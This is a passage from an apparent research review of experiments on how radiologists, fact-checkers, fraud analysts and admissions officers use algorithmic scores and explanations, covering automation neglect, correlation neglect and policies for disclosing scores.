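- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese healthcare group read the same 60 patients in all four set-ups, over four sessions. A "washout" of at least two weeks between sessions gave them time to forget what they had seen.
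- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the algorithm, then read them again with it.

The washout seems to have worked, because the radiologists' estimates moved towards a prediction that was on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. The third design doesn't rely on forgetting, but a second look at an X-ray could change a radiologist's estimate even without an algorithm.

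Most of these findings have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read the X-ray and history for all 324 cases. They measured accuracy as agreement with this panel, counting a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

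On its own, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it gave a randomly chosen patient with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. A formula that optimally combined the algorithm's prediction with an unaided radiologist's estimate reached an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve on the algorithm alone.

The radiologists didn't get that gain. Seeing the predictions influenced them, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the algorithm's by 18.3%. But on average they came no closer to the panel's verdict, and they took 4% longer.

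Clinical history reduced the average distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0%, or about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is statistically significant but small. The specialists on the panel had seen the same history, so some of the improvement could come from everyone reading the same notes.

The average effect was zero, but it varied widely between cases. The radiologists became more accurate when the algorithm gave a finding a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was there. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm.

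### Two mistakes at once

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist combines the two sources. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present:

Final log-odds = b × evidence from the algorithm + d × radiologist's own log-odds

An ideal reader has b and d equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the algorithm adds to what they already know. In this model, automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, while correlation neglect means crediting the algorithm with all of its evidence, including what the radiologist has already seen in the X-ray. (The paper calls this "signal dependence neglect", because it doesn't assume any particular form of correlation.)

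The two mistakes have different consequences, so researchers can tell them apart. A radiologist whose only mistake is underweighting the algorithm's prediction adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. The prediction never makes their decisions worse, because any decision it changes becomes the one an ideal reader would make. Automation neglect alone therefore can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

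Correlation neglect can explain this, because it can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and the algorithm gives this patient a probability of 30%. For someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, that multiplies the odds of the finding by almost four. But suppose the radiologist has already looked at the image and found it suspicious enough to estimate 50%. If the algorithm normally scores such suspicious images well above 30%, its low score is a reason to lower that estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the algorithm's evidence and their own raises it instead, to 79% if they give the algorithm full weight.

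The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the algorithm much less weight than their own judgement. With those weights, the radiologist in the example goes from 50% to 59%, which is a smaller mistake but still in the wrong direction. In the data, too, seeing an algorithm's prediction of between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although an ideal reader's estimates would have fallen.

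Agarwal and colleagues compared this model with two others in which radiologists allow for the overlap. The version with correlation neglect fit far better, with a misfit score of 3.25 against 29.27 and 32.22. They also sorted the readings by what correlation neglect would do to them:

| What ignoring the overlap does to the estimate | Share of readings | Change in error with the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
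| Moves it the right way, and no further than it should go | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error is the distance from the panel's verdict, so a negative change is an improvement. Weighted by each group's share, the three changes average about +0.002, which is why the overall effect looks close to zero. In the last group, an ideal reader would have reduced the error by 0.085.

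Radiologists lowered their estimates when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that fear of liability makes them willing to raise an estimate but not to lower one. The analysis assumes that a radiologist's unaided estimates capture everything their reading has in common with the algorithm's, and this is hard to check.

### Giving each case to a person or to the algorithm

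If reviewers are bad at combining an algorithm's estimate with their own judgement, an organisation could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case to the algorithm, to an unaided radiologist or to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the algorithm costs nothing. They treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' decisions.

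For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the algorithm's prediction. The most accurate policy reduces the harm from errors compared with giving every case to an unaided radiologist, and it saves $4.90 of the $10.

Few cases go to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction, because that option is rarely the best. Predictions near zero help radiologists, but the algorithm alone does even better on those cases and costs nothing. On uncertain cases, radiologists beat the algorithm, but they do best without seeing its prediction. If radiologists used the predictions ideally, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the prediction once a miss costs more than $100. The policy therefore depends on radiologists'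 mistakes in using predictions being hard to correct through training.

The result supports selective automation, with the unusual extra rule of hiding the score from the reviewer. A fraud system that queues its doubtful cases and displays the score next to each one shows it in the kind of case where it harmed the radiologists' performance. A study of one X-ray algorithm is not enough evidence to redesign a fraud team, but hiding the score would be easy to test.

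The calculation is limited because it treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment even if they knew they were seeing only the difficult cases. CheXpert is also an old algorithm, and a stronger one would presumably handle a larger share of the cases.

### When the advice is wrong

CheXpert's errors were real mistakes by the algorithm, but other researchers have planted errors to see whether experts catch them. A well-known early example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

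Even very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the algorithm's suggestion was right, rated only 45.5% correctly when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Diagnostic Imaging reported a significant limitation in that nobody measured how the radiologists did without any suggestion. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

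Two later studies did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. The other study, by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, appeared in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas.

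| Readers and what counts as correct | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right BI-RADS category** | | | |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | not measured |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | not measured |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | not measured |
| **Scan rated unremarkable when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm** | | | |
| Inexperienced | – | 23% | 63% |
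| Moderately experienced | – | 47% | 60% |
| Very experienced | – | 63% | 63% |
| **Cancer found when the AI had missed it** | | | |
| Ten mammography readers (median) | – | 39% | 71% |

The aneurysm study shows that inexperienced readers can do much worse with wrong advice than with none, while very experienced readers were unaffected. But the study had only three readers at each experience level, so one expert who was unusually resistant to advice could change the result.

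In the Nottingham study, readers using AI missed many cancers that they had found alone. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less intently at these images, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Yet the same readers often dismissed the AI's false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without AI. Readers can check a marked spot and reject it, but no mark prompts them to look for a cancer the AI missed. However, the order of the rounds was fixed, and readers flagged fewer images of both kinds in the second round, so part of the effect could be a general shift in caution.

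Doctors using chatbots make similar mistakes. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, run in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

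Doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points. If performance on the three cases with good advice was unaffected, the drop on the three with flawed advice was about 37 points. This trial had no group without AI either. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial in which clinicians used a customised chatbot, did have one, and clinicians with the AI scored 7 to 10 points higher than those with conventional resources.

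Experience usually gives people at least some protection against misleading algorithmic output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists in which misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases. Trainees who had completed a breast-imaging rotation did about as well with misleading output as with correct output.

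However, the people who lose most from bad advice may also gain most from good advice, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues about junior doctors. These effects can cancel out, which may explain why a later analysis of the chest X-ray data found that experience didn't reliably predict which radiologists benefited from the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues cite another reanalysis, which found that radiologists' ability to judge their own accuracy was a better predictor.

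### Too little weight or too much?

The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the algorithm about a quarter of the weight they should have, much like the online workers in ChatBench. The radiologists in Dratsch's study seem to have given it far too much. These findings conflict less than they appear to, mainly because a person can follow wrong advice without trusting the algorithm too much.

In Dratsch's experiment, the supposed AI was right on 38 of 50 mammograms. If a reader is right less often than that when working alone and can't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, their best strategy is to follow every suggestion, even though they will then misread all 12 cases where the suggestion is wrong. An accuracy of 20% on those cases could therefore come from blind trust or from a novice sensibly following that strategy. Without unaided readings, we can't tell which.

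In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size and all errors mattered equally, the AI would have to be wrong about 74% of the time before it did more harm than good. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the figure is 58%. These participants would have been worse off without the AI, although an analysis of only the cases with wrong advice would have found automation bias.

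Researchers can show that people give an algorithm too much weight only by comparing them with someone who gives it the right amount. Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison and found that radiologists gave it too little. But b is an average, and the weight that a prediction deserves varies from case to case. A quarter of its apparent weight can be too much if the prediction reflects only what the radiologist has already seen in the X-ray, but is far too little if it adds new information. The same person can therefore show automation neglect on average and still make errors by following the algorithm.

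The experiments also encouraged different levels of trust. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, each a complete answer they could adopt. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and had to give their own. It seems plausible that a complete answer is easier to accept uncritically than a number like 30%, although neither experiment tested this.

For most screening systems, the important question is probably whether reviewers trust the algorithm more in the cases where it's right, not whether they trust it too much or too little overall. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce the damage from bad advice, but it would also make them use less of the good advice, which Agarwal's radiologists were already underusing.

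### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision after getting input from the AI. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

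On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The radiology experiment was more discouraging, since its participants did no better with AI than without it.

The second comparison, against the better of the two, varied a lot with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
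| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The last two rows matter most for screening. One team used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people alone were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Automation neglect is another possible explanation. If people underweight the AI however good it is, they lose more accuracy by not following it as it improves.

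Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference on average. But the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. About 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. An organisation would predict its own result better by comparing the accuracy of its reviewers and its algorithm than by using the overall figure of −0.23.

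Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten papers included feedback on whether an answer was right, so a person in the typical experiment had no way to learn when the AI was reliable.

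Experiments with feedback had somewhat better results (g = 0.12) than those without (g = −0.17), but the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger among experiments that also explained the AI's output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This suggests that explanations help people who can check them against the truth and may harm the performance of those who can't. But the 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and no experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

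Even if Berger and colleagues are right about what people could achieve, the poor average result may describe many systems in use fairly well. A fraud analyst who blocks payments gets about as little feedback as a participant in the typical experiment, because of the selective labels problem.

More recent reviews of clinical research don't contradict this pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, with larger gains for juniors, but that full complementarity, where the clinician and AI together outperform either alone, is rare. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined newer systems and found that clinicians with a language model didn't consistently outperform the model alone.

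### Limits of old cases and low stakes

Nearly all of these experiments use closed cases, in a mixture that no clinic would see. In the Nottingham study, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong on 28. This could bias the results in either direction. People who see the AI make errors in nearly half the cases have reason to stay alert, so they might be more complacent with a real tool that is almost always right. A high proportion of cancers can also change how readily a radiologist flags an image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this concern about AI triage.

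Reviewers working on closed cases also can't gather new evidence. Agarwal's radiologists had no earlier X-rays to compare and couldn't phone the treating doctor to ask about a cough. If reviewers mainly contribute information that the algorithm lacks, these experiments exclude much of that contribution. They are a good test of how people combine two readings of the same file, but not of what a doctor or investigator adds by seeking information outside it.

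In some jobs, the person also produces the evidence that the algorithm analyzes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators performed live ultrasound scans on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy recommendations were no better after they saw its output (69.2% correct, against 69.8% before). An experiment with stored images would have missed this variation in the AI's accuracy because every operator would have had the same images.

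The effect of low stakes is harder to assess. A participant's mistake can't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of winning a $120 bonus, and the chance rose with their accuracy, but this made no significant difference. Their participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results. But a bonus is a weak substitute for liability, which might make doctors follow the algorithm more often if they could be sued for ignoring a correct warning, or less often if they could be sued for trusting a faulty one.

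Agarwal's radiologists also had no explicit time limit, unlike a claims reviewer with a queue to clear. Very few studies follow patients over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or the health system.

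## Experiments on disclosing scores, uncertainty and thresholds to the reviewer

The radiologists who gained nothing on average from an algorithm's predictions saw them only as an exact probability for each finding. An organisation could instead show its reviewers a coarse flag or nothing at all, and it could also disclose decision parameters such as the threshold or the error rates.

There are too many combinations to test one by one, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for a single measurement that would predict how well each combination works. They tried the method on fact-checking and revised their analysis in August 2026. Two of the three also ran the radiology experiment.

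### The fact-checking experiment

The participants were US adults with no special training, 1,501 in July 2024 and another 2,000 that September. They judged whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true or false. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, could search Google, and then entered their own estimate. An estimate above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct verdict and saw the right answer after every statement, which is far more feedback than most reviewers get.

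The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. They explained this to the participants and checked that they understood it.

The measurement is a function called V(x), the probability that a person reaches the right verdict after seeing a calibrated probability of x. The natural comparison is with letting the AI decide. If it rates a statement at 81% and calls it true, it will be right 81% of the time, so its accuracy is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. The first round produced about 45,000 verdicts, enough to estimate the whole curve. Here are four points on it:

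| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy of a person who sees the probability, V(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Across all statements, people who saw the AI's estimates were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people did much better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The two were equally accurate when the AI's estimate was about 33% or 69%.

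### From the curve to a disclosure policy

If the organisation is allowed to automate decisions, it compares the AI's accuracy with people's at each score and assigns the decision to whichever is more accurate. Here the AI should decide cases with scores below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest.

A coarse signal merges several scores into one, so its effect depends on V at the average of those scores. Suppose the AI rates half of a batch of statements as 24% likely to be true and the other half as 81% likely. People who see the exact scores will be right on 73% of the first half and 79% of the second, or 76% overall. If they know only that 52.5% of the batch is true, they will be right on about 63% (V at 52.5%), which is 13 points lower.

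The loss is this large because V is convex, meaning that the curve sags in the middle, and exact scores are then always at least as good as merged ones. If the curve had a different shape, hiding some scores would be better. For example, if people stopped trying whenever they saw a confident prediction, they might do better with a vaguer one. Agarwal and colleagues tested for convexity and couldn't reject it (p = 0.96), so under their method the best policy is to show the exact score on every case that a person decides.

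However, merging scores reduces accuracy very little where the curve is nearly flat, and between 33% and 69% the curve only varies from about 62% to 69%. The method therefore predicted that hiding the scores on these doubtful cases would lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points. It also predicted that if people had to decide every case, three score levels would work almost as well as exact numbers.

These predictions rest on the strong assumption that accuracy depends only on the probability a person sees. A displayed 70% must have the same effect whether the AI rated the statement at 70% or the number is the average for a group of statements rated at 50% and 90%.

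### The second round

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, registered five policies and their cut-offs before the second round began, so they couldn't adjust the policies to fit the results. Each of the 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy, in a random order.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from round one | Accuracy in round two |
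| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide everything without a score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without a score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |

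When people decided every case, showing them the AI's score raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Automating the cases where the AI was confident added another 2.6 points. Once those cases were automated, showing people the score on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Almost all of the best policy's benefit therefore came from choosing whether the AI or a person should judge each case, rather than from people using the AI's advice.

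The radiology experiment also supported hiding the score on uncertain cases, but in that experiment showing the score made people's decisions worse, while in this one it made almost no difference.

The coarse signal did as well as the exact score. Participants saw one of three calibrated probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than a coloured flag or a phrase such as "likely true". Most real flags come without a number, and this result doesn't show how people would interpret them.

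Among the participants without scores, those who decided every case knew that 65% of the statements were true, and those who decided only the doubtful cases knew that 57% of those were. The experiment therefore measures what a case's own score adds for someone who already knows the base rate, which many fraud reviewers don't know.

### Less effort and too much confidence

People did worse than the AI on its confident cases, even though they could have copied its answer, possibly because they tried less hard. In the first round, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. In the second, people who saw scores spent 45 seconds per statement, compared with 48 for those who didn't, and were less likely to click the search link.

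The drop in effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own evidence 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated below 25% and had almost no effect on other statements.

Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence reduced accuracy more than giving the AI the wrong weight did. When they declared a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimated how people combined their own view with the AI's, then calculated the effect of correcting each mistake separately. Weighting the AI correctly would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points, while correcting overconfidence would raise it by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2.

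The radiologists had the opposite problem: they gave their own reading about the right weight and the algorithm's far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but listen. If so, the two groups need different information. Telling amateurs how accurate the AI is would achieve little, and telling them how often they are wrong might be more useful. The experiment didn't include a group that got this information in summary form.

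One possible fix is to exaggerate the scores. The researchers worked out a version in which people see 100% whenever the real score is 75% or more, and 0% whenever it is 32% or less. If people took these numbers at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%, nearly as good as with selective automation. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than with honest scores.

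### When the reviewer has the same evidence

The assumption behind V(x) usually fails when the reviewer's evidence overlaps with the AI's. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reviewer always reaches the same probability as the AI and sees a coarse score of 50% for a group of statements. If the AI gives every statement in the group a probability of 50%, the reviewer is right half the time. If half the statements are true and half are false, and the AI correctly gives them probabilities of 100% and 0%, the reviewer is always right. The displayed score is 50% in both cases, so V(50%) has no single value.

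The fact-checkers were far from this extreme. Unlike GPT-4o, they could search the web, and their unaided estimates correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones). Even so, people without scores did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) in which people had only part of the information the AI had. Recommending one answer or the other worked better than showing the full score, and automation would have worked better still. This is closer to the position of a claims reviewer who reads only the file that the model has already scored. The best display for such a reviewer is whichever one gets them to follow the algorithm most often, so it's hard to see how the review improves accuracy.

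Because V describes people, the researchers could combine the 2024 curve with the scores of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, Sol alone is right 86.4% of the time. The best policy still sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it beats full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. Requiring people to make every final decision with Sol's score in front of them would reduce accuracy to 83.0%, 3.4 points below full automation.

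These are calculations, not a new experiment, and they assume that people would react to a 90% from Sol as they did to a 90% from GPT-4o. The answer key is also imperfect. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, they found that 12 of the statements had a wrong or ambiguous label.

### Scores and explanations for fraud analysts

Two older experiments tested professional fraud analysts rather than amateur fact-checkers. The same three analysts took part in both, reviewing past payments to a large online retailer. All the payments had scores in the middle band, which the retailer normally sends to human reviewers.

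Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six inputs that had contributed most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. The researchers alternated between three standard methods of choosing these inputs, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

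The analysts' accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score, then recovered to between 57% and 60% with explanations. The evidence for the fall was fairly weak (p = 0.08) and the recovery wasn't statistically significant, so these results don't establish that scores mislead people or that explanations help. Half of the payments in the test were fraudulent, a much higher share than the analysts were used to.

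Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran the experiment again with the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 payments in each condition. They also let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work. The results were quite different:

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost through errors | Time per payment | Decisions they were sure about |
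| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 27% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 33% |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 36% |

At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every payment would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any row. The revenue column is more useful than the accuracy column because it counts a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the payment and a wrongly declined customer as costing 0.8 times. By that measure, approving everything would lose roughly 13% if fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size, so the analysts were worth having. Showing them the score made no significant difference to the revenue lost.

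The score saved about 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes. The score made analysts more willing to decide on their own, but it did not make their decisions measurably better or worse for the business.

Explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue. The analysts took longer with them and felt more confident in their decisions, significantly so with LIME and TreeInterpreter. In two other conditions, the researchers replaced the explanation with randomly chosen or plainly irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of an IP address. The analysts rated this information as poor, but their decisions were about as good as with the genuine explanations.

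Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model used the same signals as the analysts. If so, its score would help them reach the same conclusion sooner without giving them new information, as the theory of overlap would predict. However, the study had only three analysts. They also always went through the stages in the same order, so some of the extra speed and confidence could have come from practice.

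Newer work also hasn't shown that explanations reliably help reviewers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of calculating SHAP-style explanations. None of them reliably made analysts more accurate or faster on complex cases, but several made analysts much more confident than they were without an explanation. The paper calls this a severe risk of automation bias.

The pattern is similar in clinical triage. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants chose the right referral 51% of the time alone, 58% with an AI's recommendation, and 60% or 62% when the recommendation came with an explanation, depending on the kind. The differences between the three AI versions weren't statistically significant, but an explanation that listed the important inputs raised agreement with the AI from 77% to 92%. The AI was right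 on 80% of these cases, so participants would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

One exception is *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), which asked people to work out where a ship was heading. They were more accurate with an evidence-based explanation than with the AI's output alone, but the explanation didn't help with the related decision of whether to send the coast guard.

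### Showing how the model works

An organisation could also show reviewers the model itself, with all its inputs and weights. In principle this should help them notice when the formula gives a silly answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

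Everyone who had a model saw the same prediction for a given apartment. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some people also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its formula, although copying the predictions would have made them more accurate.

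The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was far too high. The formula showed why, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Yet the people who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than those who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to normal US levels.

This was probably because the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that the layout was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People with the formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model.

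The participants were laypeople, and an experienced investigator might cope better with a page of weights. But a fraud team could easily copy the note. An alert that a claim is unlike those the model was trained on would direct the reviewer to the cases where the score is least trustworthy.

### A field experiment in college admissions

None of these experiments involved real decisions. Evidence from live work has to come from another kind of screening, selective college admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a US university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

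Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission. One learned from the previous year's applicants and the other from the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, a random draw decided which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers saw.

The officers saw a single score and had no way of knowing that an equally good model would have given a different one, so despite the paper's title, they saw no uncertainty. The experiment tests whether an arbitrary difference in the score changes the decision, not how officers would react if they saw both scores or a range.

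Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing reviewers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect large enough for applicants to care about.

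The paper also argues that bigger disagreements between the models didn't have consistently bigger effects. Its breakdown by size of disagreement seems to have the signs reversed for applicants whom the first model rated higher, because the admission rates printed alongside show the opposite. With the signs corrected, a higher score went with more admissions when the models were three tenths apart, whichever model gave it, but with fewer when they were five tenths apart. The results still show no steady pattern, but they look noisier than a clean finding of no effect.

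If the officers weren't swayed, they may have ignored the score, or they may have used it while treating small differences as unimportant. The experiment can't tell which. The officers also had recommendation letters that neither model had. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, with no threshold. A fraud analyst with a queue of flagged payments has less evidence of their own and a much stronger hint about what to decide.

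### Error rates and the threshold

Showing reviewers the algorithm's score for each case has the best supporting evidence of any disclosure, but even that adds little once the algorithm decides the cases where its confidence is high. Explanations and visible weights have mostly made people more confident or more inclined to agree with the algorithm, without making them more accurate. None of these experiments isolated the effect of telling reviewers the algorithm's error rates. The radiologists read about the algorithm's accuracy and the fact-checkers knew that the scores were calibrated, but everyone in each experiment got the same information, so there was no comparison group.

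*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of software that predicts the outcomes of business processes, comes closest to a comparison. People who thought the AI was less accurate were mostly less confident in their own decisions. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

None of the experiments disclosed the threshold to reviewers either. The threshold adds no information about the case for a reviewer who already sees a calibrated probability. It matters much more to a reviewer who sees only a flag, because moving the threshold changes the share of flags that are right, as it did in the insurer example. A reviewer who doesn't know the threshold has moved will misjudge how likely each later flag is to be right.

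Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much reviewers could gain from knowing what share of the statements they receive is true. In their calculation, the AI automatically accepts every statement it rates above 58% and sends the rest to people without a score. If those people judge the statements as though they were the usual mixture, in which 65% are true, they will be right 61.2% of the time. If they are told once what share of the remaining statements is true, V predicts that they will be right 65.3% of the time, a gain of about four percentage points.

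The share of true statements among those that reach the reviewer is more useful here than the 58% cut-off, because someone who knew only the cut-off would have to guess the share. For a fraud team, the equivalent of this share is the precision of the flags.

Knowing the threshold might also show reviewers how cautious their employer wants to be, and so help them apply the same standard. But it might make them treat a payment that scores 74 as almost blocked already, because the system would have blocked it at 75. A fraud team could test for these effects by telling a random half of its analysts the threshold, telling some of each half the precision as well, and comparing their decisions on the same payments.

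## Tests of designs that keep the two judgements independent

Displays and explanations change how much of the algorithm's judgement reaches the reviewer. An organisation can also change what evidence the algorithm and the reviewer each use, or collect the reviewer's opinion before they see a score. Both approaches try to stop the reviewer from repeating the algorithm's mistakes.

### An algorithm that never uses the new report

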